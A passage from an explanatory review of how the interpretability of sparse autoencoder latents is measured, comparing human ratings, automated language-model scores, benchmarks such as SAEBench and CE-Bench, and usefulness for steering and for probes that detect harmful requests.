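r = Σ(t − 2)(p − 2) / √(Σ(t − 2)² × Σ(p − 2)²) = 72 / √(64 × 104) = 0.88

The correlation is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth. Doubling all of a latent's activations would not change the correlation, so shrinkage alone does not lower a latent's score.

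An explanation can be much too broad and still score well. Suppose the language model had given the explanation "numbers" and predicted 8 for "3" and "two" and 0 for everything else. The correlation would be 0.82, nearly as high, because the passage contains no numbers on which the latent is inactive. Gao and colleagues describe a real case from the work of Bills and colleagues, in which activation occurred at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" got a high score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the score depends too much on recall, the share of real activations that the explanation covers, and too little on precision, the share of predicted activations that are real.

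### Gemini Flash's scores

Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed Gemini Flash passages that activated a latent to different degrees, with the activations converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Gemini Flash wrote an explanation and then predicted the activation of every token. The researchers had to include varied worked examples in the prompts for both steps to get consistent results.

The researchers scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders. The autoencoders covered the three types, the same three layers and three sites as the human ratings, and five or six levels of sparsity. The average correlations differed slightly between the types, but the researchers caution that correlations varied widely among latents of the same type.

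The order of the three averages is unclear from the text because the sentence that reports it is missing some words. It describes a small but notable improvement "from Gated to JumpReLU and from JumpReLU", and ends there. JumpReLU latents therefore scored higher on average than gated ones, but TopK's position depends on the missing words. TopK scored highest if they are "to TopK", whereas JumpReLU did if the researchers meant to write "from TopK to JumpReLU". The researchers give no figures for the averages, so readers have to get the order from the dashed lines that mark them in the accompanying chart.

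The baseline was an untrained JumpReLU autoencoder with random weights. Its latents scored markedly lower than those of the trained autoencoders, so the method can distinguish the two. The untrained latents' average correlation was still clearly above zero. A random direction is more active on some text than on other text because similar tokens have similar activations, and a language model can describe some of that pattern. A positive score alone therefore does not show that a latent corresponds to a concept the model uses.

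The untrained autoencoder took the residual stream at layer 20 as input. The researchers found that latents from layer 20 and from the attention output seemed to score worst, so the fairest comparison is with trained autoencoders at the same site and layer. The gap may be narrower there than in the pooled results.

Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the explanations. It did not see the true activations while predicting, but an explanation could include details specific to those passages. For the imagined latent, it might write "the word 'two', and a 3 after the name of a month", which would predict the activations in the passage above very well but miss "half a teaspoon" in another recipe. In their discussion, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the score as the ability to predict "new activations", which a reader could easily take to mean activations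 on new text.

This overlap probably raised the scores of all three types, so it affects the size of the scores more than the ranking of the types. It could also have made the types look more alike. An explanation that lists examples adds little to the score of a coherent latent, because a general description would have predicted its activations anyway, but it adds more to the score of an incoherent one. If one type had more incoherent latents, testing on the same passages would hide part of its disadvantage.

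### Small differences in large samples

The automated study included about 51,000 latents per type, compared with 135 in the human study. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the margin of error should be about 19 times smaller, if the latents are independent. For illustration, suppose that correlations for individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.25:

| Sample for each type | 95% margin for the difference in average correlation |
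|---|---|
| 135 latents | ±0.060 |
| 51,000 latents, all independent | ±0.003 |
| 51,000 latents, with a correlation of 0.05 between latents from the same autoencoder | ±0.022 |

With 135 latents per type, a difference of 0.02 would be well within the margin of error. Researchers would need about 2,450 latents per type to have an 80% chance of detecting it in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The "small but notable" differences in the automated scores therefore do not conflict with the similar human ratings. A difference of 0.02 would also matter little in practice, because a random latent from the better type would have only about a 52% chance of scoring higher than one from the other.

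The last row of the table shows the effect of clustering. All the latents came from about 51 autoencoders per type, so even a weak correlation within autoencoders would make the 51,000 latents only about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. Matching autoencoders by site and layer would remove some of this extra uncertainty, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues report neither a matched analysis nor confidence intervals for the averages.

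Even in a large sample, a small difference between the pooled averages could also come entirely from an unequal mix of sparsity levels. The researchers pooled autoencoders with very different sparsity, and since 154 is not divisible by three, the types cannot all have contributed the same number. Suppose one type had an extra, very sparse level whose latents scored 0.10 higher than those at its five other levels. That would raise the type's average by 0.10/6, or about 0.017, even if its architecture were no better.

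### Anthropic's comparison with standard autoencoders

Before the JumpReLU paper appeared, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly of Anthropic compared gated and TopK autoencoders with standard ReLU ones. They published the results in June 2024 in a Transformer Circuits update meant to be read like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. Their team had reason to check interpretability separately from reconstruction, because it had earlier tried replacing the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which improved reconstruction at a given sparsity but made the latents harder to interpret.

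The researchers scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which autoencoder each came from. They gave each latent one score from 1 to 5 for consistency and another for complexity. A consistency score of 5 required a clear pattern with no deviating examples, and a score of 1 meant no discernible pattern. For complexity, a latent for a single token such as an opening bracket scored 1, and a latent active on varied passages about "feelings of togetherness" scored 5. The DeepMind raters gave a single answer of Yes, Maybe or No, which did not measure complexity.

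Cunningham and Conerly also took more care to hide the architecture. They showed the strongest examples and the top seven intervals of activation strength, but left out the lower intervals because Gated and TopK autoencoders have noticeably different patterns of weak activations from ReLU ones, which would have revealed the type. This supports the suspicion that the dashboards in DeepMind's gated study, which included weak activations, could have revealed the architecture. However, leaving out the lower intervals meant that the scores did not cover weak activations, where a threshold should matter most.

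The researchers found no discernible difference between the autoencoders, but the sample was small. If the 100 latents came equally from four autoencoders and the scores had a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin for the difference between two autoencoders' average scores would be about ±0.55 points on the five-point scale. The researchers add that their error bars are probably too narrow, because a couple of unintelligible latents can noticeably lower an average. The result agrees with DeepMind's comparison of gated and ReLU latents. It also adds a human comparison of TopK and ReLU, which DeepMind's raters never compared.

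The update lists these autoencoders, with the number of latents in each that were active on a large share of tokens:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard ReLU | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The gated and standard autoencoders in this table are almost exactly matched in sparsity, but the TopK ones are not. The description of the hand scoring omits which autoencoders the 100 latents came from, so the raters' comparison may not have been matched for sparsity either.

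The team also scored 200 to 250 latents from each of four autoencoders with Clerp, its own automated system, which uses the correlation between real and predicted activations. A gated autoencoder and the TopK one with k = 20 scored as well as a standard autoencoder that had a lower L0 and far worse reconstruction. Sparser autoencoders tend to get higher automated scores, so the standard one may have had an advantage. But Cunningham and Conerly point out that the newer types have many fewer weak activations, which may raise their scores by making their activations easier to predict, even if the latents are no clearer at medium and high strength.

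### Token patterns in TopK and ReLU latents

In 2024 Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 small. They used Neuron to Graph explanations, which take less compute to produce than English descriptions and consist of token patterns such as "two [anything] of". For each passage that activates a latent, a program finds the shortest run of tokens, ending at the active one, that still produces at least half the original activation. It then checks which of those tokens it can replace without losing the activation, and marks them as wildcards.

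The program built each explanation from up to 16 randomly sampled activations and measured recall on another 16. Gao and colleagues therefore tested recall on new examples, unlike the Gemini Flash study. Random sampling also meant that all activations above zero counted equally, however weak.

With equal numbers of latents and similar L0, recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK as for ReLU, and precision was only slightly worse, at more than 0.9 times the ReLU value. To see what these ratios could mean, suppose that the patterns for ReLU latents had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.30. The TopK values would then be at least 0.54 and 0.45. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum:

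ReLU: 2 × 0.60 × 0.30 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.40

TopK: 2 × 0.54 × 0.45 / (0.54 + 0.45) = 0.49

Gao and colleagues take the result as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations, because TopK removes the small ones. DeepMind's gated study focused on the strongest examples, so it was poorly suited to detecting such a benefit. One autoencoder can be clearly better than another across all activations even if people rate their strongest activations similarly.

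The measure counts only short token patterns as explanations, though. A latent for sarcasm might be obvious to a person and still get a low score, because no short pattern of tokens identifies sarcasm. If ReLU autoencoders had more latents like that, they would score worse on this test without being harder for people to understand. Nobody rated the latents systematically in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the difference.

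Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues and the Anthropic update as earlier comparisons of TopK and gated autoencoders. The main text of Gao and colleagues' paper compares gated autoencoders with other types only on reconstruction and prediction loss, but the Anthropic update compares how interpretable TopK and gated autoencoders are.

### SAEBench

Later researchers have compared more types of autoencoder under more uniform conditions. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced eight evaluations for sparse autoencoders, including an automated interpretability score. A March 2025 update added newly trained autoencoders of seven types, including ReLU, gated, TopK and JumpReLU. They cover one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with three dictionary sizes and six levels of sparsity (L0 from about 20 to about 640).

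For the interpretability score, a language model (GPT-4o mini) reads passages with the active tokens highlighted and writes an explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to predict which passages in a shuffled, unlabelled set activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. The test passages include strong examples, passages sampled in proportion to their activation, and random text. The random passages can expose an explanation that is too broad, but only if they contain the misleading words. For example, the explanation "every stop" would still score well if "stop" rarely appeared in them.

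Karvonen and colleagues found it "often difficult to differentiate" gated, JumpReLU, TopK and two related types on the SAEBench evaluations. They chart the scores by architecture but give no figure in the text for how close the types were on interpretability. The finding agrees with DeepMind's human ratings of JumpReLU, gated and TopK latents, although SAEBench did not use human raters. The comparison also controls for sparsity better than the pooled Gemini Flash averages do, because the researchers trained every type over the same range of sparsity and could compare the types at similar L0.

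That control matters because sparser autoencoders (those with a lower L0) did relatively well on automated interpretability and worse on reconstruction. Larger dictionaries also scored higher, and scores rose on average throughout training. A difference in score between two published autoencoders can therefore reflect their size or training time as much as their architecture.

The comparison with ReLU shows how much training can matter. In the original version, from December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that TopK and JumpReLU significantly outperformed ReLU on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. But they warned that the comparison was not like for like. Many of their ReLU latents were dead, and the JumpReLU autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, which used different training data and trained for much longer.

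For the 2025 version, the researchers improved the training of the ReLU autoencoders, which reversed a result on feature absorption. In feature absorption, a general latent does not activate where a more specific one does. For example, a latent for words that start with S might miss "short" because another latent already covers that word. ReLU autoencoders had seemed less prone to this than the newer types, but with better training they were the most prone. The researchers attribute the earlier result to the dead latents. The results of DeepMind's gated study also depended on how well the team had trained its ReLU baseline, so a rating study with another training recipe could show a different gap between the types.

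### CE-Bench

In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) removed the language model from the scoring because its judgements can vary from run to run and are hard to reproduce. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects, and measured how an autoencoder's latents responded to them. People reviewed the list of subjects, but nobody rated any latents.

The score has three parts. The contrastive score is the largest change in any latent's average activation between the two stories of a pair. The independence score is the largest deviation of any latent from its usual activation across all the stories. In both cases the researchers rescale the differences before taking the largest, so that latents are comparable. The total is

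score = contrastive + independence − 0.25 × sparsity

where "sparsity" appears to mean a quantity that rises with the number of active latents, so the last term penalises denser autoencoders.

Gulko and colleagues applied the score to 36 autoencoders of six types, all with about 65,000 latents and trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. TopK and P-anneal scored higher than the other types, which included JumpReLU, gated and standard ReLU. P-anneal autoencoders keep the ReLU encoder, but during training their penalty changes gradually from L1 to something closer to a count of active latents.

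This ranking is weak evidence against the similar human ratings because the contrastive score for each pair of stories depends on a single latent. If one latent's responses to a story about a thriving city and a story about its decline have a rescaled difference of 0.6, and no other latent's difference is larger, the score is 0.6, even if the other 65,000 latents are all incomprehensible. The DeepMind raters judged randomly chosen latents, so an autoencoder with a few excellent latents and many poor ones could score well on CE-Bench but get low ratings from them.

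The ranking is also not independent of SAEBench. Many of the tested autoencoders came from the SAEBench collection, and Gulko and colleagues treated SAEBench's interpretability scores as the correct answers. They chose the weight of 0.25 because it matched those scores best among the values they tried. With this weight, the two benchmarks ordered 77.3% of all pairs of autoencoders the same way, compared with 70.1% without the sparsity term. Guessing would give about 50%. The 48 autoencoders in that test also differed in dictionary size and sparsity, so the benchmarks could order many pairs the same way without ranking the architectures the same way.

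The penalty also does not ensure that the types are compared at equal sparsity. It subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of density, so a type whose autoencoders happened to be sparser would still have an advantage if the true effect of sparsity were larger than the penalty. A ranking also puts one type first even when the gaps are tiny, so TopK could lead on CE-Bench while remaining hard to distinguish from gated and JumpReLU on SAEBench. DeepMind's human ratings could not rule out a small TopK advantage either.

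## What a rating of a randomly chosen latent leaves out

Raters in both DeepMind studies judged latents drawn at random from a dictionary. A latent active on a fifth of all tokens was as likely to be chosen as one active on a few tokens in a hundred thousand. But someone using an autoencoder to study a text sees the frequent latents in almost every sentence and the rare ones seldom. If two architectures differ mainly in their most frequent latents, ratings of a random sample will hardly show the difference.

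### Latents active on over 10% of tokens

Rajamanoharan and colleagues recorded how often each latent was active over about 10 million tokens, using autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B's residual stream. The JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than the gated ones did. Such latents tended to be less interpretable, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary even in the least sparse autoencoders.

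For a dictionary of 131,072 latents at that limit, the numbers are:

- frequent latents in the dictionary: 131,072 × 0.0006 = 79
- expected number among 135 random draws: 135 × 0.0006 = 0.08
- number active on an average token: at least 79 × 0.10, or about 8

All the autoencoders in this analysis had an L0 below 100, so these 79 latents would make up at least 8% of the latents active on a typical token. But a sample of 135 had only about an 8% chance of including any of them. The researchers would have needed to draw about 5,000 latents of each type for a 95% chance of including at least one.

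In a 2025 post on the team's later work, Smith and colleagues mention that the earlier ratings also left out the rarest latents because there was too little text to judge them by. Excluding them makes a frequent latent slightly more likely to be drawn. If the cut-off removed half of the dictionary, the expected number drawn would rise to 0.16.

A larger random sample doesn't solve the problem, because frequent latents make up only 0.06% of the dictionary. Even if they all scored 0.5 lower than the rest in an automated study, the average over the whole dictionary would fall by only 0.0006 × 0.5 = 0.0003.

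### Weighting latents by frequency

Smith and colleagues recommend also calculating an average in which each latent counts in proportion to how often it is active:

weighted average = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p_M s_M) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M)

Here p is the share of tokens on which a latent is active and s is its interpretability score. The p's add up to L0. An invented autoencoder with an L0 of 80 shows how far the two averages can diverge:

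| | Latents in the dictionary | Active on an average token | Share that people can interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent latents (each active on 20% of tokens) | 79 | 15.8 | 20% |
| All other latents | 130,993 | 64.2 | 80% |
| Average, each latent counted once | | | 80% |
| Average, weighted by frequency | | | 68% |

An autoencoder without the frequent latents would score 80% on both averages. Raters could measure the weighted average directly by picking a random token and then one of the latents active on it. In this example, 135 such draws would include about 27 frequent latents, without requiring any extra ratings.

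Smith and colleagues found that the ranking of the architectures changed between the two averages. They trained new autoencoders on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B and used a language model to score the latents. When each latent counted once, the scores showed no clear pattern, although gated and TopK autoencoders were slightly ahead. With weighting, gated autoencoders seemed to score best at low L0. No one has repeated this comparison with human raters, but it suggests that whether architectures are judged "similarly interpretable" depends partly on how the latents are counted.

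The L0 penalty does little to discourage frequent latents, because it depends only on the sum of the frequencies. A latent active on 20% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as 200 latents active on 0.1% each. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. For example, if a latent with frequency p adds p + p²/0.1 to the penalty, the frequent latent adds 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, while the 200 rare ones together add only 0.202.

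The new penalty removed most of the frequent latents. Reconstructions were slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU loss, but still compared favourably with those of gated and TopK autoencoders. This partly answers a worry in the JumpReLU paper that gated autoencoders might already be close to the best fidelity possible without very frequent latents. If they were, JumpReLU's advantage in fidelity would have come from latents that the raters almost never saw.

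However, removing frequent latents may only hide the problem. Smith and colleagues point out that the penalty could split one uninterpretable latent into several less frequent ones that are no clearer, and that gated autoencoders may do the same. The frequency histograms in the JumpReLU paper are consistent with this. At an L0 of about 70, the gated autoencoders have a surplus of latents active on 1% to 10% of tokens. 800 latents active on 1% of tokens add as much to L0 as 80 active on 10%.

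### What frequent latents do

A latent that looks meaningless on a dashboard may still represent something the model uses. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) tested whether frequently active latents are a by-product of training. They took activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of an autoencoder's frequent latents, and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. The new autoencoder learned hardly any frequent latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of less frequent latents did not do this, so the frequent latents seem to reflect something in the model's activations.

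Some of these latents have a simple function that text samples would not reveal. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 output tokens it affects most begin with R. A rater could recognise this from the list of promoted tokens. Two others form a pair that tracks how uncertain the model is about the next word. Latents of this kind are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and they usually promote obscure tokens that rarely appeared in training. A rater would probably answer No, even though the pair's function is easy to describe.

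Other frequent latents seem to change their meaning from one passage to the next. In one text, a pair of latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues amplified such latents while the model was writing and had a language model judge which side of the pair the result resembled. The results were unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when compared with examples from the same passage, but in 53% to 80% when compared with examples from other passages. The researchers can't rule out that these latents represent something general that is hard for people to interpret. Either way, a dashboard that mixes excerpts from many texts would make them look incoherent.

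Gao and colleagues examined the most frequent latents in autoencoders for GPT-2 small. The same two were always the most frequent, with one becoming more active towards the end of a passage and the other towards the beginning. Gao and colleagues also found pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions. The less frequent latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable, and they suspected a failure of training. Sun and colleagues think that such pairs represent a single line in the space of activations. An autoencoder needs two latents for this because a latent's strength can't be negative. A rater might answer No under either explanation, but only a failure of training would be a fault in the autoencoder.

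### Explanations that fit only the strongest examples

Raters can also misjudge the latents they do see. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that comparing an explanation with the strongest examples measures only recall. The imagined latent from earlier is active on 3,350 quantities in recipes. If the text contains 20,000 such quantities, the explanation "quantities in recipes" is wrong about the 16,650 on which the latent is inactive. A rater who sees only text that activates the latent can't discover this. The inactive text on the gated study's dashboards would rarely help, because a random passage is unlikely to be a recipe.

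A more thorough method is to have people mark whether the concept is present in each input, including inputs where the unit is inactive, and then correlate their answers with the activations. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron, with three raters for every image in their dataset. *Beyond Top Activations*, a later version of the work presented at CVPR 2026, describes two ways to reduce the cost.

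The first is to choose the images more carefully. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a random sample of 300 will probably contain none. The researchers use a model that takes little compute to guess where the concept occurs, show raters more of the informative images, and correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. This cuts the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

The second is to combine the answers in a way that allows for mistakes. In a test with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 13% of answers were wrong. When a concept is present in only 1% of images, most Yes answers are then false alarms. If two of three raters say Yes, a majority vote counts the concept as present, but Bayes' rule gives

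prior odds × likelihood ratio = (0.01/0.99) × (0.87/0.13) = 0.068

or a probability of about 6%. (One Yes and the No cancel out.) If all three say Yes, the probability is about 75%. Combining answers in this way reduces the number of ratings needed about threefold, and the two methods together reduce the cost about 40-fold.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested explanations of neurons in vision networks, so it is uncertain how well the savings would carry over to language models. Error rates could be higher for text, because it is harder for most people to decide whether a passage is about to refer back to something than to see whether a photograph shows a lizard. The method also scores a given explanation, so a poor score may be due to the explanation rather than the neuron.

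### Finding the odd one out

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid written explanations. A judge sees five short passages with some tokens highlighted and has to find the one that does not activate the latent. The other four activate it with similar strength. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the answer is either right or wrong, unlike a choice between Yes and Maybe.

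The latents came from four TopK autoencoders trained on MLP outputs of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Human judges averaged 65% accuracy across 56 latents, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. Passages with weak activations were harder to judge, but accuracy remained well above chance. Judges were over 80% accurate on about a third of the latents and under 30% accurate on one in seven.

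The researchers also varied the task so that all five passages activated the latent, but one at a different strength from the rest. If a latent meant the same thing at every strength, a judge could only guess, and would be right 20% of the time. When shown the weakest example alongside four of the strongest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weakest 51% of the time. At least some latents therefore responded to different things at different strengths.

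Paulo and Belrose also measured how well different judges agreed on the same latents, which the gated study could not do. Over the 56 latents, the rank correlation between human accuracy and the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic language model, was 0.85. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's. A normal approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 0.93 for the correlation between the two people.

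These figures are encouraging, but the human judges were the authors, and each saw only three to five sets of passages per latent in the smaller comparison. With four sets, a single mistake changes a latent's accuracy by 25 percentage points. Claude also tended to rate latents as less interpretable than people did. This would bias a comparison of architectures if a language model underrated one architecture's latents more than another's, even if it ranked the latents within each architecture much as people do. The study can't show whether this happens, because all its latents came from TopK autoencoders.

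### Interpretability scores and steering

Even a perfect measure of interpretability might not identify the most useful autoencoder. Autoencoders can be used for steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to the model's activations to change its output. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders of five types, at six levels of sparsity, on three language models, and measured their interpretability with SAEBench's automated scores.

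For steering, another language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text that gets a 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

The researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 (every pair of autoencoders is in the opposite order) to 1 (every pair is in the same order). Overall, τ was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

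| Autoencoders compared | Number | Kendall's τ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 18 | 0.42 | 0.016 |
| TopK | 18 | 0.39 | 0.027 |
| ReLU | 18 | 0.36 | 0.039 |
| BatchTopK (a variant of TopK) | 18 | 0.32 | 0.071 |
| Gated | 18 | −0.20 | 0.26 |
| All types, L0 about 50 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| All types, L0 about 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.074 |
| All types, L0 about 160 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The negative value for gated autoencoders could easily be due to chance. If it is real, a higher interpretability score would be a good sign in a JumpReLU autoencoder but not in a gated one, and equal scores would not imply equal usefulness. The relationship was strongest in the sparser autoencoders and weaker, but still positive, at L0 values of 80 and 160, which are close to the two denser targets in the JumpReLU rating study.

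Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which improved steering considerably. They report that the correlation between interpretability and utility disappeared after this selection (τ = −0.07). But this correlation is with the percentage improvement in steering, not the final score. If selection raises one autoencoder from 0.10 to 0.30 and another from 0.20 to 0.40, the second steers better both before and after selection but improves by a smaller percentage. So the result doesn't show that interpretability is unrelated to how well the selected latents steer.

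### Detecting harmful requests

In DeepMind's own test of usefulness, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes, which classify inputs using a weighted sum of a model's activations, to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They tested the probes on other datasets and on jailbreaks not seen in training, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary probe on the residual stream ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly, even on the new data.

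The researchers expected probes that used only a few latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because they would be less able to fit accidental patterns. A probe with a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

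These experiments show that an autoencoder can fail at a practical task even if its type has done well in human ratings. They used JumpReLU autoencoders, so they don't show which architecture is most useful. Smith and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have failed because it missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly, or because harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts.

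Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test is weak evidence about the quality of the autoencoders. He argued that even if an autoencoder decomposed activations perfectly into understandable latents, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. A negative result would count against that use of interpretability in general.

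Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post and of both rating papers, replied that his doubts about sparse autoencoders also came from other failed applications and known defects. He added that if sparse autoencoders are justified by their practical use, they should help with tasks that people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted slightly worse performance, but took the large gap as a sign that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection is convincing about the completeness of the dictionary, since an ordinary probe can combine all the information in the activation and is trained for exactly this task. It is less convincing as an answer to Nanda's practical point.

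Neither side's argument makes human ratings redundant. They directly check whether latents make sense to people, and Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the standard for automated scores. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offered the ratings only as a proxy for usefulness, but some uses depend on people understanding latents. While preparing the probing experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmless from harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. The researchers corrected the data, although they think they might have found the error another way.

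Marks proposed a fairer test of the same kind, in which people read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. A rater's mistake would then have a measurable effect, because excluding a relevant latent or keeping a misleading one could make the classifier perform worse on new data.
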